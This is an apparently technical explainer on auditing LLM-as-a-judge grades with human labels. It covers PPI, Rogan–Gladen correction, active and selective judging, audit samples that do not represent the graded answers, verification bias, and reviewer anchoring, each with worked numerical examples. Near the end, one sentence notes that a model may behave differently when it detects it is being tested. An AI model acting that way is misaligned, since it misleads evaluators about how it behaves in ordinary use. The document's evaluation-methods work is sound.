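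When Zrnic and Candès repeated the Pew experiment with a poor model, trained on only ten responses, choosing items by the model's uncertainty could give wider intervals than random sampling. Retraining the model after every 100 new responses solved this and saved 30–35% of the labels compared with PPI. None of these experiments used a language model as a judge, so the savings may differ for a team auditing a judge's grades.

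### Errors that come with high confidence

If people audit only the items where a model reports low confidence, they will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Language models are often overconfident, and these errors may be the most harmful.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong but the judge passes them with an uncertainty of 0.01. If the team sets audit probabilities by uncertainty alone, each of these answers has a 0.05% chance of being audited. The team then has a 95% chance of auditing none of them, in which case the interval will probably be too narrow. If the team audits one, it counts as 2,000 errors. The estimate is still right on average, but the 100 answers alone give it a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points.

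The mixing in step 3 addresses this objection. With an equal mix, every answer has at least a 1% chance of an audit, so no error counts more than 100 times. People will find about one of the 100 confident errors on average, and these answers now add a standard deviation of only about one point, but the chance of auditing the most uncertain answers falls from 5% to 3.5%. A minimum audit rate lets a team estimate how many confident errors there are, but the audits will find very few of them. If each one is dangerous, the team needs another way to find them.

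How much to mix depends on how well the uncertainty predicts errors. Zrnic and Candès choose the amount using earlier labelled data where they have it, and otherwise suggest an equal mix. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimate the size of the errors from earlier labels or an initial batch and choose the mix that gives the smallest variance. They also guard against the worst case within an assumed range of error in these estimates.

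In a test on the Pew data with a model trained on few examples, standard active sampling gave a smaller effective sample size than random sampling and varied much more from one trial to the next. The robust version did better than both. In theory it is never less precise than random sampling, but the proof requires a large sample and a good estimate of the best mix.

More recent methods also try to make item selection less sensitive to bad uncertainty scores. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into audit probabilities, aiming to minimize variance. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends active sampling to quantities that involve comparisons between items, and mixes in random sampling as a standard step.

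*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) chooses each new item from all the unlabelled ones and can update the model after every label. Every remaining item must have a minimum chance of being chosen. An earlier sequential method by Zrnic and Candès goes through the items in a fixed order and cannot return to one it has skipped. Across eight datasets, the newer method was more efficient than the sequential one in the vast majority of settings. Compared with PPI or plain random sampling, the extra adaptivity sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. So a team with 200 audits and no evidence that its judge's confidence is meaningful has good reason to audit at random.

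### Accepting some verdicts and passing on the rest

So far the aim has been to estimate an average, which does not require any single verdict to be right. But sometimes a team needs to rely on individual verdicts, for example to decide which of two replies to use as a training example. It can then use audits to set a confidence threshold, accept the judge's verdicts above it, and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person.

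Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a guarantee for this kind of selective judging. The user chooses an acceptable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, $\delta$. The method finds a confidence threshold $\lambda$ such that

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random choice of audited items. To find the threshold, the method starts with a very high one, such as 0.999. It counts how often the judge disagreed with people on audited items above that threshold and calculates an upper limit for the true rate. If the limit is no higher than $\alpha$, it tries a slightly lower threshold, and it stops at the first failure.

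Suppose a team wants 90% agreement and accepts a 10% chance of failure. At a threshold of 0.95, the judge disagreed with people on 5 of 100 audited items. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is 9.1%, so the threshold passes. At 0.90, the judge disagreed on 15 of 200 items, or 7.5%, but the upper limit is about 10.5%, so this threshold fails.

The guarantee holds even if the judge is overconfident. If the judge's most confident verdicts are often wrong, even the highest thresholds fail, and the method accepts few verdicts or none. A confidence score that better predicts agreement with people lets it accept more. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo overestimated its agreement with people, both in the probabilities it gave and in the confidence it stated when asked. They therefore ran the judge several times with examples of different people's preferences, and treated disagreement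 between the runs as a sign of low confidence. On AlpacaEval, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.22 to 0.10.

They then used three judges in order of cost: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. If the cheapest judge's confidence was below its threshold, the comparison went to the next one. If none was confident enough, the system gave no verdict. The experiments stopped there, but in practice a person could take over. On Chatbot Arena, with 500 human labels for setting the thresholds and $\delta$ at 10%, the results over 1,000 random splits were:

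| Target agreement | Average agreement | Comparisons that received a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| 85% | 86.2% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 48.1% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. The selective method met the 85% agreement target in 91% of the splits, consistent with its guarantee. A simpler method, which picked the lowest threshold where GPT-4's measured agreement reached 85%, met the target in only 54% of the splits because it did not account for chance variation in the audited sample.

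The guarantee assumes that the audited items are a random sample from the same population as the items the judge will grade. Jung and colleagues tested a case where this was false by setting the thresholds on replies from one group of models and judging replies from another. The method still reached its target in more than 90% of the splits, but at the 90% target, the share of comparisons with a verdict fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. Both groups came from the same website, however, and a larger change could break the guarantee. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average over accepted verdicts, so agreement could be much lower on one topic.

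Several papers extend selective judging. *SCOPE* (2026) presents another method for comparing two replies that limits errors among accepted verdicts. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several judges because a single judge's confidence is often a poor guide in such comparisons. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among more than two options. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge can search the web before abstaining. Items that are still uncertain are meant for human review, but the experiments leave them out.

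Leaving out the uncertain items is a problem if the team also wants to measure how good a model is, because those items differ from the rest. When Jung and colleagues collected more human votes, an average of 90% of people agreed with the majority on comparisons the system had judged, but only 82% did on those it had left undecided. At the 85% target, the system would leave about 3,680 of 10,000 comparisons undecided, far more than 200 audits can cover. The team could audit 150 of those at random and 50 of the 6,320 with verdicts. To estimate results for all 10,000, it would count each audited undecided comparison as about 25 comparisons and each of the other audited ones as about 126.

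## What happens when the audited sample is unrepresentative?

Teams often don't know how likely each answer was to be audited. Their labels may come from an older model, or reviewers may have chosen which answers to check. Lee and colleagues point out that teams tend to collect gold labels in advance and keep them fixed, while new outputs arrive in batches of varying quality. The audited sample then differs from the target population, and a correction that works well for one kind of difference can fail badly for another.

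In each of the next three examples, the judge grades 10,000 answers and half of them are correct, so the right result is 50%.

### More correct answers in the audited sample

Suppose 150 of the 200 audited answers are correct, perhaps because they came from a stronger model. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the audited sample and the target population, and only the share of correct answers differs. Statisticians call this *label shift*.

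The judge rejects 15 of the 150 correct answers and passes 15 of the 50 wrong ones, so its average error is zero. PPI therefore leaves the raw score at 60%. Rogan–Gladen corrects the raw score using only the judge's error rates, which haven't changed, so it still gives 50%.

The 95% interval for PPI, about 54.5% to 65.5%, excludes the true value. The Rogan–Gladen interval includes it but is about twice as wide, from about 39% to 61%.

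Under label shift, the average PPI result is

$$J\theta + (1-J)\,\theta_a,$$

where $\theta$ is the share of correct answers in the target population and $\theta_a$ is the share in the audited sample. Here that is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60. The worse the judge, the closer the result is to the audited share. PPI++ does worse still, at 66%, because it gives the judge less weight and the unrepresentative labels more.

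Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with the target accuracy fixed at 50% and the audited accuracy varying from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout, but PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed. By the formula above, the PPI estimate would range from 40% to 60%.

### Different errors on the target population

Suppose that half of the audited answers are correct, as in the target population, but the judge's specificity is 0.7 on the audited answers and 0.5 on the unaudited ones. This could happen if the target population contains more wrong answers that sound convincing.

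The judge passes 4,500 correct answers and 2,500 wrong ones, for a raw score of 70%. Its scores appear ten points too high in the audits, so PPI gives 60%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 67%, which is further from the truth. The judge's pass rate is ten points higher than expected from its audited error rates, and dividing by J increases that excess to 17 points. The gold labels alone give the right estimate here because the audited sample has the same share of correct answers as the full set.

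Rogan–Gladen is therefore the most fragile of these methods when the judge's errors change.

### Audits of passed answers only

A team may check only the answers it plans to use, which are the ones the judge passed. If people check 200 passed answers, they will find about 150 correct and 50 wrong. Because the judge passed all 200, its sensitivity appears to be 1 and its specificity 0. J is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which leaves the Rogan–Gladen correction undefined.

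PPI still produces an estimate, 0.60 + (0.75 − 1) = 35% correct, which is impossibly low. The judge passed 60% of all answers, and about 75% of those are correct, so at least 45% of all answers are correct. Nobody has checked the 40% that the judge rejected, so the true share could be anywhere from 45%, if they are all wrong, to 85%, if they are all correct. Auditing more passed answers would estimate those limits more precisely but would not narrow the 40-point gap between them.

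Moving 50 of the 200 audits to randomly chosen rejected answers solves the problem and gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy or another invasive check after a positive screening test than after a negative one. If researchers study only the patients who had the check, the screening test looks more sensitive and less specific than it is. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for cases where some patients with negative results also have the check. Their method estimates the disease rate separately for patients with positive and negative results, then applies those rates to everyone who took the test.

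The same calculation works for a judge. Suppose people check 160 answers that the judge passed and 40 that it rejected, and find that 120 of the passed answers and 5 of the rejected ones are correct. These counts alone give a sensitivity of 120/125, or 0.96, and a specificity of 35/75, or 0.47. But the judge passed 6,000 of the 10,000 answers and rejected 4,000. If 75% of all passed answers and 12.5% of all rejected ones are correct, as in the audit, then the judge passed 4,500 correct answers and rejected 500. The corrected sensitivity is 4,500/5,000, or 0.90, and the same reasoning gives a corrected specificity of 0.70.

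The correction assumes that the audited answers with a given verdict are like the unaudited ones with that verdict. It fails if, for example, reviewers chose which rejected answers to audit by looking for ones the judge had probably misjudged.

### What each method assumes

Lee and colleagues list five estimators and the equality each one needs. Their fourth is equivalent to PPI++ for pass/fail verdicts in large samples and appears under that name in the table below. The table also shows what each method gives in three of the situations above, where the true value is always 50%.

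| Method | What must be equal | 75% of audited answers correct | Specificity 0.7 in audits, 0.5 in target | 160 passed and 40 rejected audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | The judge's pass rate and the true share of correct answers | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Gold labels alone | Share of correct answers in the audits and the target | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| PPI | The judge's average error in both | 60% | 60% | 42.5% |
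| PPI++ | Share correct among passed answers, and among rejected ones, in both | 66% | 56% | 50% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity in both | 50% | 67% | 16% |

No method is correct in more than one column. Only Rogan–Gladen is correct under label shift, but it gives 16% when people have audited too many passed answers, because this selection distorts the apparent error rates. A team that didn't choose its audits at random therefore needs to know how the sample was selected before it can choose a correction. If the sample is unrepresentative in several ways at once, all of these corrections may be wrong.

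### Reusing one model's audits for another

Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates, so a team could audit one model, keep the estimated rates and use them to correct the scores of every later model without further human work. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, using Qwen 2.5 7B as the older model with gold labels and Gemma 3 12B as the newer model without any.

The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. They saw each model's reasoning but not the letter of its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The gold labels came from the benchmark's answer key. A random third of the questions formed the audited sample, and the rest formed the test set. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets. Both corrections used the same total number of labels.

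| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's audits for both models | PPI++ with audits of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |
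| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 (−0.083 to +0.060) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw scores ranked Qwen higher, and the shared correction made this error much larger. Both of the shared correction's intervals exclude zero, so a reader would be confident in the wrong conclusion.

Mistral Large passed 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers gives an accuracy of 24%, but the true accuracy was 77%. The error came from a large difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, so the correction counted many of the correct Gemma 3 answers it had rejected as wrong.

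Fiedler derives the size of this bias. If $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the new model's sensitivity and specificity minus the audited model's, and J comes from the audited model, then with many audits

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}.$$

For the earlier example in which specificity fell by 0.2, this gives (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.6, or about 17 points. Dividing by J would still be necessary with PPI++. Fiedler proves that if the audits come from another model, PPI++ is right on average only with a weight of 1/J, which makes its result the same as Rogan–Gladen's.

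Auditing both models removes the mismatch, but in biology Rogan–Gladen was then too imprecise to be useful. With Mistral Large as the judge, its interval for the difference between the models ran from −0.635 to +0.528. PPI++ found the right sign but overestimated Gemma 3's lead by about nine or ten points. Even with twice as many labels, its estimates were +0.142 and +0.133, and both intervals excluded the true difference.

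Fiedler attributes this to the judges' poor quality, but that does not fully explain it, because PPI++ should be right on average even with a poor judge if the audits are a random sample. All the results come from a single random division of the questions, which may have been unlucky. Even so, an error of about 3.5 standard errors, as in the Mistral Large result with twice the labels, would be very rare.

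### Checking whether reuse is safe

Fiedler recommends that anyone who wants to share audits between two models first estimate J for each model and the difference in J, with confidence intervals. In biology, J was 0.29 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen with one judge and 0.35 lower with the other. Neither interval included zero, which is a clear warning against sharing audits between these models.

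In maths, the check looked acceptable because J was at least moderate for both models and the intervals for the difference included zero. Yet the shared correction made Qwen appear clearly better, although the two models were almost equally accurate. With Mistral Large, J was 0.12 lower for Gemma 3 (interval −0.253 to +0.016). An interval that includes zero can also include differences large enough to matter, especially when the models are so close in accuracy. Fiedler therefore treats the check as a source of warnings, not as grounds for approval.

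Sensitivity and specificity can also shift in opposite directions and leave J unchanged. If the example judge's sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.8 while its specificity rose from 0.7 to 0.8, J would still be 0.6. But the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old rates would give an estimated accuracy of 33% for a model that gets half of its answers right.

A similar problem occurred in Fiedler's test of engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was 0.16 lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. The interval for that difference excluded zero, but the interval for the difference in J did not. The true difference in accuracy was 1.2 points, but the shared correction gave an estimate of 20.8. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have given a warning both here and for Mistral Large in maths.

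The difference between two raw scores can also be right by accident. In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were correct. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled and the raw difference was almost exactly right.

These checks require gold labels for the new model, which reusing error rates was supposed to avoid. Fiedler suggests a team could audit several models first and share error rates across them only after the rates prove stable. That still assumes the next model will be like those already audited.

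### Correcting for measured differences

If a team knows why the audited sample differs, it can sometimes repair the estimate. Suppose the judge's specificity fell from 0.7 to 0.5 because it is worse at finding mistakes in long answers, with a specificity of 0.8 on short answers and 0.4 on long ones. Long answers make up a quarter of the audited sample and three quarters of the target population, and half of the answers of each length are correct.

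Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and combining the results. The judge passes 55% of the short answers and 75% of the long ones. With the right error rates for each group, both corrected scores are 50%, and so is the combined score.

*Importance weighting* does the same thing by making the audited sample resemble the target population. Each long audited answer gets a weight of 3 and each short one a weight of 1/3, and PPI then gives 50%. The estimate is less precise because most of the weight is now on 50 long answers. The 200 audits provide about as much information as 86 equally weighted ones.

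Both methods assume that the team has measured everything that matters. If a confident tone also misleads the judge, and the target population has a larger share of confident answers at each length than the audited sample does, dividing answers by length won't correct for the difference. The audited sample must also contain some of every kind of answer in the target population.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, found that this second requirement can fail completely. They asked judges for the probability that each answer was correct, then used labels from one task to adjust the judges' probabilities on another. In an artificial test with enough overlap between the two samples, estimated weights worked as well as the true ones. Between real tasks, such as mathematics and summarisation, weighting made no difference. A program that compared the wording of the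 questions could tell the tasks apart almost perfectly, so no labelled questions were similar enough to the new task to deserve extra weight. Describing the questions another way might reveal more overlap.

### Carrying a judge's probabilities to a new task

A judge that reports 90% confidence may be right only 70% of the time. *Recalibration* uses labelled answers to fit a rule that converts the stated confidence into a more accurate probability. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a rule fitted on one task still works on another. They tested 1,176 such transfers, using 13 judges, eight tasks and answers from two small models.

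The rules Afrin and Shihab tested included two common ones, *temperature scaling* and *Platt scaling*. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. Platt scaling adds a second, which can shift them all up or down. They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

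In the main set of 448 transfers, with eight small open judges, Platt scaling fitted to the old task made the probabilities worse 34% of the time. A fifth of these fits gave nearly every answer the same probability, based on the old task's share of correct answers and almost regardless of the judge's output. Temperature scaling made the probabilities worse in 13% of transfers when fitted to the old task, and in 9% when fitted to just 16 answers from the new task. With four stronger judges, whose original probabilities were better, Platt scaling made the probabilities worse more than half the time.

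Afrin and Shihab show why comparing the share of correct answers on the two tasks can't reliably predict these failures. Suppose that a judge gives half of the answers a probability of 25% and the other half 75%. Those probabilities are right on one task but reversed on another, where the answers rated at 25% are correct 75% of the time and vice versa. On each task, half of the answers are correct, but the judge's probabilities are off by 50 points on the second.

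In the experiments, the correlation between the accuracy gap and how much Platt scaling worsened the Brier score was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. With answers from the second model, it was 0.09.

The researchers also built a formal test that rejects a rule only when the labels show, with 95% confidence, that its error on the new task is too large. Its rejections were almost always correct, but they were rare. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each task, it caught only 13% of the bad transfers. The 16 labels were far more useful for fitting a new rule than for testing the old one.

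Each transfer had only 24 test answers, and the gold labels came from automatic rules such as unit tests and text overlap, so the individual results are noisy. But the advantage of a few labels from the new task appeared with answers from both models.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

When a team can't estimate an error rate on the target population, it may still be able to put a plausible upper limit on it, which gives a range for the true score instead of a single estimate.

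If people have audited only passed answers, the true share of correct answers in the example lies between 45% and 85%. If the team assumes that a rejected answer is no more likely to be correct than a passed one, at most 75% of the rejected answers are correct, and the upper limit falls to 75%. If other evidence shows that the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.8, the 45% of answers that are correct and passed make up at least 80% of all correct answers, so the upper limit is 0.45 / 0.8, or about 56%.

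The same approach works when specificity may have changed. In the example where the judge passes 70% of the answers, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8 give a true share between 50% and 71%. These ranges don't include sampling error, so an interval that did would be somewhat wider.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use limits on error rates for a different purpose, which is to keep the estimate from settling on implausible error rates when there are few labels. They estimate the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explain both the audits and the judge's other verdicts, considering only error rates within the limits. By default, the limits are 75% intervals calculated from the audited sample.

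In tests, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that used one pair of error rates for all the data. A version with separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

Shen and colleagues assume that the audited and unaudited answers come from the same model and that the judge behaves the same way on both. If the judge behaves differently, limits from the audited sample can exclude the true value. In the example where specificity fell to 0.5, the judge correctly rejected 70 of the 100 wrong answers in the audits. The method would then consider only specificities from about 0.64 to 0.75, which excludes 0.5.

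Limits that guard against a change in the judge have to come from outside the audited sample, for example from the same judge's record on many other tasks. These limits may be very wide. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large's specificity ranged from 0.28 to 0.80 across the four subjects and two models.

### When reviewers record only good work

Some review processes record approvals but not rejections. A team might check its most polished outputs, keep the ones it likes and never look at the rest. If people have approved 150 of 10,000 answers, the approvals alone prove only that at least 1.5% are correct.

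Machine-learning researchers call this *positive-unlabelled* data, because the only labels are positive ones. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a way to correct a judge that compares pairs of replies when people have confirmed only some of the preferences:

1. A reward model, which the researchers don't retrain, turns each reply into a list of numbers. Subtracting the losing reply's numbers from the winning reply's gives a direction that represents the improvement.
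2. The method removes human-confirmed comparisons whose directions are unusual for their type of question.
3. It matches a fixed share of the unchecked comparisons to the confirmed ones, choosing the matches that make the directions as similar as possible overall.
4. If an unchecked comparison has only a weak match, the method reverses the judge's verdict.

With Mistral-7B as the judge, agreement with people rose by 8 to 26 percentage points in all six question categories. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by up to 7 points in four categories and fell slightly in the other two. With Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, it fell from 64% to 52% in one small category.

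The method assumes that the replies people prefer are better in similar ways, and that the judge's mistakes point in other directions. It also requires an estimate of the share of unchecked verdicts that are right, which determines how many to match. Zhang and colleagues estimated this share from comparisons with human labels. If people checked only easy or polished replies, the estimate would be too high for the rest, and the method would leave too many wrong verdicts in place. The experiments used random divisions of human-labelled data, so they didn't test how the method performs when reviewers choose what to check.

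### Differences that the data cannot reveal

The old audits and the new verdicts are not enough to tell whether a change in the judge's pass rate comes from the model or the judge. The example judge passes 60% of the answers from a model that gets half of them right. If it passes 70% of a later batch, the model may now get 67% right while the judge stayed the same, or the model may still get 50% right while the judge's specificity fell to 0.5.

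The pass rate may also stay the same when the model's accuracy has changed. If accuracy falls to 40% and the judge's specificity falls to 0.6, the judge still passes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60% of the answers. Every correction based on the old audits still gives an accuracy of 50%, and nothing in the data shows that this is wrong. Fiedler notes that even audits of the right model can become unrepresentative if its later responses differ from the audited ones, and that comparing values of J won't detect this.

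Afrin and Shihab prove that the problem is general. They imagine two possible new tasks that look identical without labels. In one, an answer is correct 25% of the time, and in the other, 75%. A method that sees no labels from the new task must give the same probability for both, so it is off by at least 25 points in one of them. Distinguishing them requires new labels or an assumption about how the tasks are related.

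The same difficulty affects attempts to remove a judge's known biases. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), Xu, Zeng and colleagues study judges that compare pairs of answers and may favour elaborate ones. If $\theta_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $x_i$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a brief one, and $c$ is the judge's bias towards elaboration, the judge's preference for answer $a$ over answer $b$ depends on

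$$(\theta_a + c\,x_a) - (\theta_b + c\,x_b).$$

Adding one point to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting one from $c$, the judge's preference for elaboration, leaves the expected verdicts unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the verdicts whether elaborate answers win because they are better or because the judge prefers elaboration. In 48 sets of comparisons, Xu and colleagues confirmed that the data contained no information about $c$, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

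Software can still produce a "debiased" ranking, but only by assuming that elaboration or length is unrelated to quality. When researchers created answers that met this assumption, the correction raised the share of the best answers that five biased judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On real summaries, where people tended to prefer longer ones, it reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

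Xu and colleagues offer two ways to get the missing information. A team can collect some trusted comparisons and use the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the original ranking does. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule never approved a harmful correction in their tests, although they ran too few tests to rule out a failure rate as high as 6%. The rule was also cautious. With 40 labels, it approved only 59% of the corrections in cases where elaboration was in fact irrelevant to quality.

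The other way to test for bias is to show the judge a brief and an elaborate version of the same content. If the extra words add nothing of value, any consistent preference that isn't explained by the order in which the judge sees the versions must be bias. This works only for features the team thought to vary.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so its test answers may not represent its answers in ordinary use.

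The most dependable remedy is a new random audit of the target population. Even testing whether the old audits still apply takes many labels. If the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5 and half of the answers are correct, a team needs about 170 new audits to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Those 170 labels would give a valid estimate without the old audits, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way.

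## What if the human reviewers are wrong?

A new random audit deals with an unrepresentative sample, but not with mistakes in the gold labels. All the corrections so far treat the reviewers' labels as the truth. They move the judge's score towards the score the reviewers would have given if they had checked all 10,000 answers.

Suppose the reviewers pass 98% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. They would pass 4,900 of the 5,000 correct answers and 500 of the 5,000 wrong ones, or 5,400 in total. With randomly chosen audits, PPI, PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen all converge on 54% instead of the true 50%.

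If the human reviewers are wrong, adding audits narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value. When the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the PPI++ interval from 200 audits runs from about 48% to 60% on average and contains the true value about 73% of the time. With 2,000 audits, it runs from about 52% to 56% and contains the true value only about 2% of the time.

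Reviewers' mistakes also change how good the judge looks. The direction depends on whether the reviewers and the judge get the same answers wrong.

| Reviewers' mistakes | Judge's agreement with the labels | Judge's measured J | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Unrelated to the judge's | 0.77 | 0.53 | 54% |
| Only on answers the judge also gets wrong | 0.86 | 0.71 | 54% |

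In the last row, the judge seems better than it would with perfect labels, because nobody notices the mistakes it shares with the reviewers. This could easily happen if the same convincing but wrong answers mislead both.

Reviewers have a sensitivity and a specificity, just as a judge does. If the team knew both rates, it could apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the reviewers' pass rate and recover the true pass rate: (0.54 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.50. But the two rates are hard to find when there is no better source to compare the reviewers with.

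### Seeing the judge's verdict first

Some mistakes come from how a team runs its audit. Reviewing software often shows the judge's verdict and asks a person to confirm or change it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*.

Suppose the reviewers would label every answer correctly on their own, but confirm half of the judge's mistakes if they see its verdict first. They then accept 750 of the 1,500 wrong answers that the judge passed, and reject 250 of the 500 correct ones that it rejected. The judge's agreement with the labels rises from 80% to 90%, although the judge hasn't changed, and the corrected score is 55%.

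Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of this order on 150 people in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases, with witness testimonies that pointed to guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment matched the testimonies in the first two cases but contradicted them in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment. The other group first confirmed or modified that assessment and then gave their own judgement.

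In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment. Seeing a correct assessment first seemed to help, but in a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, this benefit disappeared while the harm from wrong assessments remained. When the testimonies pointed to innocence, people who had seen a wrong assessment put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for people who hadn't.

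Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, overstates this experiment's result in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* when she cites it as evidence that people usually agree blindly with a judge. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong assessment. By the reported counts, another 67 chose "medium" when they had to confirm or modify it, so the AI more often made people unsure than persuaded them. The experiment doesn't show what those unsure people would choose if their only options were pass and fail.

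The usual remedy is *blind review*, in which people grade an item without seeing the judge's verdict. Agudo and colleagues' results show that judging first is not enough. When the people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. A team should therefore use the label the reviewer recorded before seeing the verdict, and treat any later change as separate information.

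These participants were laypeople judging court cases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied anchoring in labelling itself, with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, five people labelled the themes in each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none.

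The workers' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when they worked without suggestions and by 81–87% when they saw suggestions, depending on how the software displayed them. GPT-4's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of its labels were right with how many it missed, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, so the score rose only because the human labels changed. The workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. Because the themes were open to interpretation, the experiment can't show which set of labels was more accurate.

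People don't reliably catch the worst errors either. In the experiment described in *Putting a human in the loop*, people monitoring an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance adjusted 64% of the estimates with small errors but only 60% of those with large ones. Warnings may help people avoid picking up an AI's biases. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports this effect in a set of experiments, with no sign that it depended on whether the AI's errors were false positives or false negatives. Model judges may need the same protection, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise the independence of their evaluations too.

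Dietz points out a drawback of blind review. A person who must give a long answer a single score against a complex rubric without help may overlook something, and often revises the criteria while grading. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, she proposes that people decide which pieces of information an answer should contain and a language model look for them in each answer. This makes the human task easier, but the model can still match information wrongly, so someone has to audit the matching.

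### How often experts agree

Even careful experts who work independently often disagree about open-ended work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured this on an OpenAI benchmark of 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal document or designing a part. The tasks were based on work that took professionals an average of seven hours. Experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a human professional, and took over an hour for each comparison.

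The blinding was imperfect. Models often had recognisable habits, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Each expert's verdict $H$ was 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts on one item was

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|,$$

so a tie and a clear preference counted as half an agreement. On average, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time.

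The experts' own inconsistency hides part of the difference in accuracy between the grader and an expert. Two experts agree 70.8% of the time, and the grader agrees with an expert 65.7% of the time, a gap of about five points. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are no ties, one of the two pieces of work is really better, and experts make independent mistakes at the same rate. Each expert is then right about 82% of the time and the grader about 74%, a gap of about eight points. Even a perfect grader would agree with a single expert only about 82% of the time.

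The grader agreed less with experts when it assessed work from OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models often favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparisons and describe the automatic grader as experimental.

Some of the disagreement between experts comes from preference rather than error. They also judged style, format and relevance, on which two competent people can disagree. A team has to decide in each case whether someone made a mistake or the question has more than one reasonable answer, because the remedies differ.

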